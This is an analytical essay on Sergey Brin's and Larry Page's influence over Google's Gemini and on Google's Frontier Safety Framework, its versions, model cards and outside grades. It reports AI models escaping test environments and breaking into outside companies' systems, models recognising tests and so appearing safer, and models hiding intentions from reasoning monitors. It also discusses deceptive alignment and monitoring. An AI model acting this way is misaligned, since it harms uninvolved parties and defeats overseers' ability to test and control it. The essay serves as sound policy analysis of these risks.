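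Brin also began to advocate releasing products before they were perfect. Early in 2024, Gemini's image generator produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis, and Google had to stop it from drawing people. Brin said that Google had "definitely messed up", and blamed a lack of thorough testing. Later that year, Shibu reported in Entrepreneur, he said that Google should let the public experiment with AI, provided it told them that the system would "periodically get stuff really wrong". He was defending the products Google had in 2024, and his approach is sensible for a tool whose worst mistake is an embarrassing picture. It would be a poor rule for a system that could do serious damage the first time it went wrong.

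### Authority without a title

In September 2026, Business Insider spoke to eight current and former employees about Brin's influence. The Indonesian newspaper JawaPos summarized the resulting report in *Campur Tangan Sergey Brin Makin Besar di Gemini* (2026). According to that summary, Brin often works in a small kitchen area on the second floor of Google's Gradient Canopy building in California. Several of Gemini's technical leaders work there too, and Pichai comes by a few times a week. They make important decisions about Gemini there, with less bureaucracy than elsewhere in the company.

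A former senior employee said that Kavukcuoglu has clearer authority in the hierarchy, but that Brin, as a founder of Google, can remove obstacles in a way nobody else can. One of the biggest obstacles is access to computer chips. Smartmania's *Sergey Brin se vrátil do Googlu*, a Czech summary of the same report, says that even the Gemini team has to apply formally for chips and get managers' approval. Some teams get around the shortage by working for other groups in exchange for those groups' chips. Brin reportedly concerns himself with how big the models should be, when to launch them and how to reach AGI.

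In *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, a Reuters investigation, Cai (2026) reports, based on a single anonymous source, that Brin has used his implicit power as a founder to push resources towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Another source said Brin had backed Kavukcuoglu. Google declined to answer questions about Brin's recent involvement, but a spokesperson said Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on the laboratory's major decisions.

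Formally, Brin can only advise, but a manager would find it hard to refuse him because he and Page can together choose the directors who appoint Pichai. He seldom needs to use that power, since Pichai and Kavukcuoglu also want Gemini to catch up. Their shared aim makes it difficult to say how much of what has happened is due to him. Brin told an audience at AGI House, a community for AI developers in California, that people "a little bit exaggerated" how much his presence was helping Gemini, according to the partial transcript in *Where Frontier AI Is Headed* (2026). He described himself as a "rabble rouser" who pushes Kavukcuoglu and the team.

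The obvious safety drawback of this arrangement is that Brin could speed up a risky project without having to answer for the result. People with titles, such as Dragan and Pichai, are responsible for safety at Google. Brin advises from outside that chain of responsibility, and his advice probably leaves few records. He could also use his influence to get chips for safety research or to delay a launch that frightened him. Cai's article describes no case in which he overruled a safety decision.

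### The memo of February 2025

On February 26, 2025, Brin sent a memo to Google's Gemini staff. The New York Times reported it first, and The Verge printed the full text in *Google's cofounder tells AI staff to stop 'building nanny products'*. Brin wrote that competition had "accelerated immensely" and that "the final race to AGI is afoot". He thought Google could win if it greatly increased its efforts.

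Much of the memo is ordinary management advice. Brin called 60 hours a week "the sweet spot of productivity" but warned that much longer hours could cause burnout. He complained that people who did the bare minimum demoralised everyone else, and he recommended being in the office at least every weekday. He wanted clear responsibilities, simple technical solutions, and tools that didn't take 20 minutes to run a small program. He also wanted researchers to try many ideas in small experiments before using a lot of computing power on any of them, because too much large-scale work tended to produce minor tweaks that only improved test scores.

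These were recommendations, and Ma reports that they didn't change Google's official policy of three days a week in the office. Some employees told The Verge they found it ironic to hear this from Brin, who had retired with Page just before the AI boom and arguably left the company without direction.

Brin was urging Google to move faster towards AGI, a goal that the company and its competitors already had. Li (2025), in *Sergey Brin says ‘final race to A.G.I. is afoot’*, points out that Google had announced a Gemini model two months earlier as a step towards AGI. Altman had written at the start of 2025 that OpenAI already knew how to build AGI and was turning to superintelligence.

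The memo's last item is headed "No punting". Brin wrote that Google couldn't "keep building nanny products", because its products were "overrun with filters and punts of various kinds". He wanted Google to build capable products and trust its users. A chatbot punts when it declines to answer or sends the user elsewhere. In 2024, for example, Gemini responded to many harmless questions about elections by suggesting that people try Google Search.

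Brin was complaining about product safety measures, the filters and refusals that limit what a user can get out of Gemini. Removing them would not make the model more likely to deceive its developers or resist being switched off. The Verge's writer described Brin as "seemingly" pushing to remove Gemini's guardrails, which is a fair reading only if "guardrails" means these restrictions on users. The memo doesn't mention alignment research, tests for dangerous capabilities or the monitoring of AI agents.

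Brin's complaint still had some bearing on serious harm, because a filter that blocks a silly question about politics may work much like one that blocks a request for help with a biological weapon. His advice to "trust our users" is good for political questions but terrible for weapons requests. If one user in a million were dangerous, to use an invented figure, a product with 500 million users would have 500 dangerous ones. Brin made no exception for such cases, but he was writing a short note to engineers who already worked under detailed safety rules, and it would be unfair to read the omission as a request to help terrorists.

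Google's rivals had the same complaint about their own products. Two days before Brin's memo, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and advertised that it made 45 percent fewer unnecessary refusals than its predecessor. Anthropic's leaders are among the most worried in the industry about losing control of AI, so wanting fewer unnecessary refusals is poor evidence that someone is unworried about that risk.

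**Code that improves AI.** An earlier item in the memo attracted less attention but is more relevant to loss of control. Under the heading "Code matters most", Brin wrote that AGI "will happen with takeoff, when the AI improves itself". *Takeoff* is a sharp acceleration in AI progress that happens because AI systems are doing the work. A model that is good at programming can write and run experiments on how to train models. Successful experiments lead to a better model, which can then run better experiments. Brin expected this to need "a lot of human help" at first, and concluded that Google's programmers and scientists should use Google's own AI to become the most efficient in the world.

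His remarks at Stanford help explain why he cares so much about this. He argued that better algorithms had contributed more to AI's progress over the previous decade than bigger computers had. He compared this with the problem of calculating the motion of many objects under one another's gravity, where improvements in method had far outpaced growth in computing power. If he is right, an AI that can devise better algorithms could speed up progress a great deal without new data centres.

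Takeoff worries many safety researchers because people might not be able to keep up. If a laboratory's engineers can carefully check 100 changes to its training software each week and its AI agents start proposing 1,000, the laboratory must let most of the changes through unread, trust other AI systems to check them, or accept a slower pace than its competitors. A flaw in one generation of models could also pass into the next. Brin doesn't discuss these problems in his memo. He predicts that the technology will need human help, but he doesn't commit to keeping people in charge.

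Google may still have such a commitment, since Kavukcuoglu has said that people will oversee this work. Many other AI companies also want to automate AI research, including some whose leaders are afraid of it. Someone might want takeoff because they believe machines should replace people, but they might also just want to beat OpenAI.

### Falling behind in code

Fourteen months later, Brin told Google's AI staff that they were losing the part of the race he had said mattered most. The Information, a technology news site, first reported this second memo in April 2026. TechRadar's *We must urgently bridge the gap* quotes him calling on Google to catch up in "agentic execution", the ability of AI systems to carry out long tasks by themselves, and to turn its models into "primary developers" of code. Other outlets quote the sentence slightly differently, so its exact wording is uncertain.

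Brin's tone hardened between 2025, when he made recommendations, and 2026, when he wrote that every Gemini engineer "must be forced to use internal agents" for complicated tasks, according to *Sergey Brin said Google needs to catch up to Anthropic*. Google DeepMind also formed a "strike team" to improve its coding models. Capital Brief's *Google launches strike team to improve AI coding models*, summarising The Information's report, says that DeepMind's researchers considered Anthropic's coding tools better than Gemini, and that Brin and Kavukcuoglu were directly involved. The team focused particularly on code that Google could use internally, which requires training models on the company's own software. LongPort's *Anthropic Closes In* connects the effort to the larger goal of AI that improves itself.

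Cai reports that Brin addressed hundreds of employees at a town hall the same month and urged DeepMind to move faster. Anthropic had just previewed Claude Mythos, a powerful new model. Gemini had briefly led its competitors in November 2025, but Anthropic and OpenAI had overtaken it again.

Google then presented its new flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, at its developer conference in May 2026 and promised to release it in June. It missed that date and another in mid-July, and still had not released the model at the start of August. Nolan counts three missed deadlines. Two of Cai's sources said that Google had postponed the model by two months because it still lagged behind its rivals in internal tests, especially in coding. Neither reporter attributes the delay to safety concerns, so it is not evidence that Google had become more careful.

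The failure also suggests that Brin's power had limits. He had told the Gemini staff in February 2025 that code mattered most and that their models had to work on Google's own code. Yet an engineer told Nolan that Google failed to make coding a priority that summer because it was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. Cai's sources blamed a shortage of computing power, disagreements among Gemini's many leaders, and bureaucracy. At AGI House, Brin admitted that Google had been late to focus on coding. If he could direct resources wherever he liked, he should have been able to prevent the delay. Either his influence was weaker in 2025 than it later became, or even a founder with a quarter of the votes can't easily redirect a company of Google's size.

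Some staff liked having Brin around. One engineer described him to Nolan as "incredibly hands-on" and said he had never seen Hassabis walk around the part of the office where people worked on Gemini. A former employee said that Hassabis was "known but not seen". Google replied that Hassabis was often in the London office, regularly visited California and covered both time zones.

But the hours Brin recommended were hard to sustain. The engineer who praised him had been working 60-hour weeks for a long time, and said that constant crunch time "usually doesn't work that well" because people burn out. Nolan's other sources also described low morale. Google answered that AI was intensely competitive and that some of its researchers had publicly said they were excited about their work. Exhaustion could also affect safety, because tired people tend to miss things, though none of the engineers claimed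 it had led to a dangerous mistake.

### What Brin has said about AI risk

Brin's most careful public statement on the subject dates from 2018, when he was still president of Alphabet. In his annual letter to shareholders, he called the revival of AI the most significant development in computing in his lifetime and warned that such powerful tools brought "new questions and responsibilities", as PhoneArena's *Google co-founder Sergey Brin is cautious about the future of AI* reported. He asked how AI would affect jobs, whether it might manipulate people and whether it was safe. He described safety concerns as ranging from "sci-fi style sentience" to the testing of self-driving cars, and called for responsibility, care and humility. Although he included the more extreme fears, the phrase about science fiction suggests that he didn't find them very pressing.

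Brin's later remarks are more relaxed. When the president of Stanford asked in December 2025 whether people were ready for the speed of AI's progress, Brin answered that there were "doom and gloom forecasts here and there" but that the technology was making people more capable. He added that AI systems were still "periodically dumb enough that you're always like supervising them anyway". This was a reasonable description of the chatbots of 2025, but it is reassuring only as long as AI keeps making obvious mistakes, which Brin was working hard to eliminate. He also said that nobody knew whether intelligence had a ceiling.

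At AGI House in June 2026, somebody asked Brin what would come after AGI. He had no answer, but said that if you could work it out, you would have "a fantastic company on your hands". Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Sergey Brin Sees A Path To AGI But Not Beyond It* quotes him as defining AGI as AI that can improve itself, though he thought it was probably more correct to define it as the ability to do anything a person can do. He said he hadn't had much time to play with Google's new video model because he was "deep into self-improvement game".

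Brin works on making AI improve itself, yet he has strikingly little to say about what happens when it does. A critic could fairly call this careless, but it doesn't sound like successionism, which is a definite opinion about what should happen next. Other things he said that day are mild evidence against his holding that view. He argued that people would go on excelling at activities in which AI surpassed them, as they have in chess and Go. He also said that he wouldn't change his own biology to connect with today's models, and would wait until the technology was much more mature. A year earlier, in the All-In interview, he said that AI models tend to perform better if you threaten them, even with physical violence. He may have been half joking, but someone who believed digital minds deserved equal consideration would probably have found that troubling.

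Hassabis has been much more willing than Brin to talk about slowing down. In July 2026 he proposed an American watchdog that would receive new models 30 days before launch and could coordinate a slowdown, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*. He warned that people weren't giving themselves the time and space to get AI right. Brin said nothing similar in his first memo or his Stanford talk, and at the April town hall he asked for more speed.

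The two positions do not necessarily conflict. Hassabis wanted a rule that would bind every company, and a person can support such a rule while trying to win without one. Hassabis himself ran a laboratory that was racing to build AGI. But according to two of Cai's sources, he was no longer managing Gemini by then, having passed that job to his deputies soon after getting the model started in 2023. Three weeks after publishing his plan, he also stopped running the laboratory day to day, while Brin, who wanted to go faster, kept his influence over Gemini. Cai's sources attribute the change mainly to Google's wish to catch up, and none describes a dispute over safety.

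### Page since 2019

The December 2022 meetings are the most specific sign that Page has influenced Google's AI since he left his post. Hassabis gave a vaguer one in a February 2026 podcast interview, when he said that Brin had been "in the weeds, programming", while Page was involved in more strategic ways (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*). Hassabis called the founders' engagement fantastic.

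Hassabis was running Google DeepMind at the time, so he was in a position to know. But he was also promoting the company, and he had reason to be polite about the two shareholders with the most votes. "Strategic" could refer to anything from long talks about AGI to advice on how much to spend on data centres. His remark makes it hard to argue that Page has nothing to do with Google's AI, but it doesn't show what he wants from it.

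Page also financed Kittyhawk, a company that tried to build small electric aircraft and announced in 2022 that it was closing. In March 2025 The Information reported that he was setting up a new company, Dynatomics, with a small group of engineers. It planned to use AI to design physical objects and have factories make them. This industrial software would serve human manufacturers, and building it does not require any particular view of digital minds.

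At Stanford, Brin said that Page was as ambitious as ever, and joked that Page would reject almost any plan as not ambitious enough, because it should cover "not just the solar system, the galaxy". Tegmark's account of the party in Napa Valley has a similar theme, but Brin was talking about the early days of Google and didn't say who or what Page expected to live in the galaxy.

The report of Page's 2022 meetings is about chatbots and search, and Hassabis's remark is about strategy in general. Neither connects Page to a decision about how Google tests its models, how many safety researchers it employs, or when it would stop.

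## Google's safety rules for Gemini and how it has kept them

Google's Frontier Safety Framework sets out when a Gemini model is too dangerous to release. Google DeepMind first published it in May 2024, becoming the third AI company to adopt such a policy, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a researcher at GovAI, an AI policy research institute. These policies are useful evidence about a company's attitude to loss of control, because the company has to decide which outcomes count as harm and what it would give up to avoid them.

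### How the Framework works

The current edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, came out on April 17, 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+*, found that it was still the newest in late September. In the framework, a *critical capability level* is a set of abilities that could lead to severe harm if Google took no precautions. A *tracked capability level* is a lower threshold, for harm that would be significant but not severe.

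| Level | What a model at this level can do | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (tracked) | Help people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant harm | None specified |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (critical) | Help the same people enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
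| Cyber (critical) | Help with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (critical, exploratory) | Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour where the stakes are high, with severe results | Level 2+ |
| Stealth and situational awareness (tracked) | Understand its own circumstances and evade basic oversight so well that Google can't rule out its significantly undermining human control | None specified |
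| AI research acceleration (critical) | Speed up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates, and has already done so | Level 3 |
| AI research automation (critical) | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Level 4 |

The security levels concern a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without Google's safeguards. Google took the levels from RAND, a research institute, and added Level 2+ to guard against disloyal insiders and well-funded attackers who don't work for a state.

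Before Google first releases a new flagship model outside the company, testers run "early warning evaluations", which measure how close the model is to each level. They give the model tools and extra computing power to avoid underestimating what a determined user could get out of it. For the two AI research levels, Google also looks at how much the model has sped up Google's own engineers, because it doubts that any outsider would try harder than they do. Later versions of the model need a full assessment only if they are meaningfully more capable.

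Google sets an alert threshold a little below each critical level. If a model crosses it, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and prepares a response. The response is usually to add safeguards, but Google can instead raise the alert threshold if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level.

If the model has reached a critical level, Google must protect the weights, add safeguards such as monitoring and user verification, and test whether people can get around them. It must also write a *safety case*, a reviewable argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A tracked level requires a lighter assessment and no safety case. In both cases, Google cannot release the model publicly until "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk.

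For stealth and AI research capabilities, Google also requires this approval before it uses a model internally for high-risk work, such as automating AI research or building security systems. This matters because a model could escape human control before its public launch.

The rules also give Google a lot of discretion. It can skip the full assessment when it gives a model to a few trusted testers, and it can accept weaker security than it recommends if other companies protect similar models no better. When deciding whether safeguards against misuse are good enough, it can consider what people can already get elsewhere. If a rival has released an equally capable model with poor safeguards, a criminal can use that one, so releasing Gemini adds little danger. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every company follows it, the least careful company sets the standard for all of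 them, and each can truthfully say that its own model added little danger.

It is also unclear what would make Google stop developing a model. The Framework makes adequate security a condition of further development, so Google would in principle have to pause work on a model whose weights it couldn't protect. But Google judges what is adequate, and it doesn't require the other safeguards for further training. The acceleration level has another weakness, since Google can only confirm that a model has reached it after AI progress has sped up. That is rather late for a company whose co-founder expects AGI to arrive through takeoff, although the alert threshold should give some warning.

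### Who decides

Version 3.1 added a section on how Google governs the process, but it is only one short paragraph. Google writes that it has clearly assigned responsibilities and has procedures for escalating problems, but it doesn't name the people or committees responsible. The GovAI researcher points out that the section also doesn't specify who can block a release or what happens when teams disagree. Part of the answer comes from Rohin Shah, who said of his job at Google DeepMind that his team could only advise against a launch and that Pichai could overrule its advice.

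iXBT.com, a Russian technology news site, reported in August 2026 that 90 specialists who assess Gemini's risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, would move in September from Google DeepMind to the division that handles public policy and government relations. This could make them more independent, because they would no longer work for the people trying to finish Gemini. However, their new division also has reasons to prefer reassuring results, because its job is to keep governments on good terms with Google.

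Google does not guarantee outsiders a part in the process. It says it will involve external experts "as needed", but does not specify when or what it will show them. Anthropic, by contrast, has promised to seek outside review of its own risk reports under certain conditions. The GovAI researcher still considers version 3.1 a meaningful improvement overall, because it deals with some risks before they become severe and takes insiders more seriously.

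California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act now make parts of such policies a legal obligation by requiring the largest developers to explain how they manage severe risks. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote separate documents to satisfy these laws, while Google appears to rely on the Framework. The researcher tentatively welcomes Google's approach because he doesn't think separate documents were necessary. But companies have an extra reason to word their promises loosely if those promises may have legal force.

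### What each version changed

Version 1.0, dated May 17, 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI policies. The autonomy level concerned a model that could acquire resources by itself and use them to keep extra copies of itself running. That would be one way of losing control of a model, but Version 1.0 did little to address models that hide their intentions.

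Google addressed this on February 4, 2025, with version 2.0 of its safety framework. The new version dropped the separate autonomy level and added rules on *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well under supervision while pursuing its own aims. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) described the worry as models that might trick humans into giving up control. Google proposed using automatic monitors to read a model's written reasoning, and admitted that it would need new methods once models could defeat the monitors.

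On the same day, Google withdrew its weapons pledge. It was loosening its rules on military use of its AI while tightening its rules on what the AI might do by itself. Without further explanation, the two changes don't show a single attitude to safety.

Version 3.0 followed on September 22, 2025. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) called it Google's most comprehensive approach yet. The new version added the level for harmful manipulation, whereas OpenAI had removed persuasion from the main risks in its own policy five months earlier. It also gave more attention to models that might resist attempts to direct them or shut them down, and extended safety reviews to some large-scale uses of AI inside Google.

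Version 3.1 is the only update that Google released without a separate announcement, though Google amended the post about version 3.0 on the same day. The largest change was the tracked levels, which affected deception in two ways.

Versions 2.0 and 3.0 had two levels for deceptive models, which Google called exploratory. The lower one used nearly the same words as today's stealth level. The higher one described a model that might undermine human control even while people monitored its reasoning. Version 3.1 improved the lower level by giving it a regular process of assessment and approval, but classified it as a risk of significant rather than severe harm. Version 3.1 has no direct successor to the higher level.

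Google's reasoning seems to be that a deceptive model is severely dangerous only if it can also speed up or automate AI research, which the two critical levels cover. This is plausible, because a deceptive model with modest abilities can do only limited damage. It is less convincing if people have already given the model access to a power company's computers or a military network. The GovAI researcher thinks stealth is arguably the most important tracked level to get right, and criticises Google for not saying which tests would show that a model had reached it. Google DeepMind's researchers had published 16 such tests in 2025, five for stealth and 11 for situational awareness, but the Framework doesn't say what results would show that a model had reached the level.

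Even so, every version of the Framework treats losing control of AI as something to prevent. Someone who thought people should let digital minds be free would be unlikely to write a rule that requires closer monitoring of a model because it can evade oversight. But Page didn't write the Framework. Google DeepMind (2025) credits version 2.0 to Lewis Ho, Celine Smith and other staff. The Framework is good evidence of what those staff believe, and weaker evidence of what Google's leaders would do if following the rules became expensive.

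When OpenAI revised its safety policy in April 2025, it listed the danger of models undermining their safeguards as a research topic, without a fixed threshold. Google had by then published two thresholds for deception, though only exploratory ones. On paper, Google therefore paid at least as much attention to deceptive models as OpenAI, whose chief executive had publicly warned of human extinction.

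### The missing model card

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25, 2025, without publishing a model card. But at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it had committed to disclosing what its models could and couldn't do and to being open about how it assessed their risks. It had earlier made similar promises to the US government, according to Fortune (2025). On April 2 a spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but Google still hadn't published one a week later.

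Google published a short model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro in mid-April, about three weeks after the model's release. An AI governance expert called the card "meager" and "worrisome" (quoted in Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Google published a longer card at the end of the month.

In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, organised the letter, and Time reported it. The signatories, who included the former defence secretary Des Browne, asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public could use it, to give a timetable for future safety reports, and to name the outside bodies that tested each model.

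Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments. It said its models, Gemini 2.5 Pro among them, went through rigorous checks, including by Britain's AI Security Institute. But it confirmed to Time that it had given the institute the model only after the March release. Google had described that release as experimental, and it published the longer card well before it declared the model generally available in June.

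The Seoul commitments set no deadline, so whether Google broke them depends partly on how one defines "experimental." The parliamentarians had the better argument, because Google offered the model free to ordinary users within days, and labeling it experimental didn't make any dangerous ability harmless. If companies can postpone their reports by calling a launch an experiment, the public will learn about the risks only after being exposed to them.

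The lapse is still poor evidence of indifference to digital successors taking over. Google was hurrying to catch up with its rivals, and a month earlier Brin had told the Gemini staff that the final race to AGI was under way. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April with no safety report, arguing that it wasn't a frontier model. Both companies had testing programmes and treated safety reports as something that could wait.

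### Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 Argon

Google did better with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Besides the model card, it published a report comparing the model with the Framework's thresholds. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had reached no critical level, though it had crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind acknowledged in the report that its estimates of the harm from chemical, biological and nuclear scenarios were "highly uncertain" because there is little historical or experimental data.

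Google initially restricted access to its next major model. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced it in *Gemini 4 Argon* on September 30, and Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported the same day that Google was withholding it from the public. The first outside users were members of Google's Fairwind programme, which serves governments and trusted organisations that defend computer systems. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* quotes Google as saying that it was also taking part in the US government's voluntary process for examining models before release, and would improve its safeguards with early testers' help.

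Google gave trusted defenders and its own teams a version of Gemini 4 Argon without the usual limits on cyber work, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*. Anthropic had restricted its Claude Mythos Preview in a similar way months earlier. Such access seems reasonable for people who need to find weaknesses before criminals do, provided Google chooses them carefully and watches for stolen accounts.

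*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published on October 13, presented Google's approach to the model's safety and security. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the full account, with chapters on loss of control, alignment and testing by outsiders. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the AI blogger thezvi welcomed the report's 217-page length but found much of it frustrating.

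Google could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching three of the Framework's levels: the critical levels for cyberattacks and biological information, and the tracked level for stealth. So Google was saying publicly that its newest model might be close to being able to evade human oversight. It said it had responded with new safeguards, including a system that monitors AI agents and alerts a dedicated response team. Google found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but humans remained involved.

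Argon is much better than earlier Gemini models at recognising when it is being tested, which makes the safety tests harder to trust. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model misbehaves in one of every 100 tasks that it doesn't recognise as tests, and never in those it does. If it recognises none of 1,000 tests, its developers should see about ten cases of misbehaviour. If it recognises 900, they will see about one, and may conclude that the model is ten times safer than it is. The blogger found mixed evidence on how much this had affected Argon's results.

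Argon's written reasoning is readable by default, which helps the monitors. The model can often hide its intentions from them when it has a reason to, but doing so makes it worse at difficult tasks. This fits Shah and Farquhar's argument that a model needs to write down the steps of a hard problem. Google says it avoids training Argon on what the monitors report, because that might teach the model to conceal its plans. It urged other companies to avoid this too, although it means giving up an easy way to make a model look better. Google can't monitor Gemini's reasoning on the Pentagon's classified networks, however.

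The blogger also complained that Google switched between older models when making comparisons in the report, so that Argon always came out ahead, and that it gave scores without explaining what they meant. Google kept many details of its safeguards vague to protect trade secrets. He worried about the industry's growing reliance on overall judgments instead of fixed tests, because how well such judgments work depends on whether the people in charge care about safety or only want to appear to. He thought the decisions at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had been reasonable so far, but that none of the three was willing to commit itself.

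### The break-ins during a test

In May 2026, a Gemini model broke into the systems of three outside companies during a test. The public learned of this only in September, when the Wall Street Journal reported it and Google confirmed it. The report described Gemini models as escaping their testing environment, according to Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*.

A model told to attack a practice target may keep attacking beyond the exercise because nothing stops it, so an escape of this kind doesn't prove that the model was scheming against its developers. The difference hardly matters to the companies involved. Google failed to contain a system it was testing because it might be dangerous, and the failure harmed people who had never agreed to take part.

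The delay of about four months is harder to defend than the accident. Google may have needed time to investigate and to let the companies repair their systems. But its security researchers normally give other firms 90 days to fix a software flaw before publishing it. Other laboratories were running similar tests that summer and could have benefited from the warning.

OpenAI had a comparable accident in July, when its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, during testing. *Prepameten model umetne inteligence*, a Slovenian news report, notes that OpenAI revealed its models' role the same month. OpenAI had less choice than Google, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack. It might have taken longer to disclose its role if Hugging Face had kept quiet.

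The Framework did not oblige Google to tell the public. It says that Google will aim to inform governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. Google's model seems to have broken into three companies without reaching any critical level, so a disclosure rule based on a model's capabilities may not cover what it has actually done. When Google launched Argon, it listed stronger test environments and monitoring for misalignment among the safeguards it wanted to improve, so it had at least recognised the problem.

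### How outsiders have graded Google

The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts grades the main developers. The panel considers how each company assesses risks, what harm its current products do, its safety framework, its plans for controlling far more capable systems, its governance, and how much it tells the public.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 |
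|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C |
| xAI | D | D |
| Meta | D | D |

Google came third in both editions, somewhat behind Anthropic and OpenAI and well ahead of xAI and Meta. In December no company, including those whose leaders say they are most afraid, received more than a D for plans to control far more capable systems, the category most relevant to digital successors.

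The institute isn't neutral, since it campaigns for stricter control of AI and Musk was an important early donor. But his company xAI did badly, so there is little sign that the panel favoured the institute's supporters.

SaferAI, a French non-profit that examines how companies manage risk, graded Google more harshly. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35 percent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18. Time reported that Google's score had dropped partly because of the missing information about Gemini 2.5. The two organisations disagree about whether Google is better than Meta, which suggests that small differences between grades depend on what the graders measure. Both sets of grades predate version 3.1 of the Framework, the break-ins and the long report on Argon.

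### What rivals have promised

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, listed twelve developers with policies like Google's. Anthropic's policy was the first and for a long time the strictest. From 2023, the company promised to pause developing more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind.

Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new policy, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued, roughly, that if a careful company stops alone, careless ones will carry on without it. In return, it promised to publish regular risk reports and plans for improving safety. The GovAI researcher would like Google to do the same.

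OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when it reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Google never made a pause pledge as firm as Anthropic's, so it had less to withdraw. Google argues in the Framework that some precautions do society little good unless the whole industry adopts them. All three companies now make some of their precautions depend on what competitors do.

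If even Anthropic's safety-minded founders decided they couldn't promise to stop alone, competition is enough, without Page's beliefs, to explain why Google didn't promise it either. Competition doesn't explain as well why Anthropic still offers more outside scrutiny than Google does.

A company can also do more than its policy requires. Axios reported that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August 2026 after the attack on Hugging Face, although it had loosened its rules the year before.

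### Regulation and slowing down

Hassabis has argued for more oversight than the Framework provides. Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI* describes the American watchdog he proposed in July 2026. Laboratories would submit their models voluntarily at first, but reviews might later become compulsory. Evaluators would test for cyberattacks, biological threats and attempts by AI agents to bypass their safeguards, and would update the tests every quarter. The rules would cover the most capable models from any country, whether or not their weights were published, and would exempt less advanced work by start-ups and universities.

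The exemption is sensible, since a small laboratory can't afford the same reviews as Google. It also partly addresses the common suspicion that large companies ask for regulation to keep small ones out. Google would still benefit if its rivals had to join the system, but this doesn't make the proposal insincere.

People who are more worried than Hassabis found it too weak. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* quotes Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objecting that Hassabis had no plan for what to do once a model proved dangerous. Soares also thought Hassabis had passed over how much experts disagree about the chance of total catastrophe, which some put near 5 percent and others at 50 percent or more. His first objection goes a little too far, because Hassabis did suggest that the body could coordinate a slowdown, but stopping an unwilling company is much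 harder than coordinating willing ones.

The essay also shows how far Hassabis is from the position that Tegmark attributes to Page. He wrote that robust safeguards would be necessary to "maintain control of increasingly agentic, recursively self-improving systems", and that people could solve the technical problems only if they gave themselves enough time. He supports companies slowing frontier development together, but doesn't propose that Google do so alone.

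In September 2026 Amodei, by then Anthropic's chief executive, argued more urgently for a slowdown in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside the laboratories, an agreement among companies about the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic immediately committed to having the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

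Google's position on slowing down is less clear than Altman's or Zuckerberg's. It isn't known to have endorsed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter by employees of AI companies, and Hassabis's personal support for slowing down doesn't commit Google to it. Since the August reorganisation, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai have been the ones who decide whether to delay a Gemini model.

Pichai signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence for Google on September 29, the day before the launch of Argon, alongside the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The companies promised stronger internal controls and better monitoring of their systems, and the Associated Press reported that the accord also provides for an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The Framework lacks these measures. But the accord is voluntary, and a company that ignores it faces no legal penalty.
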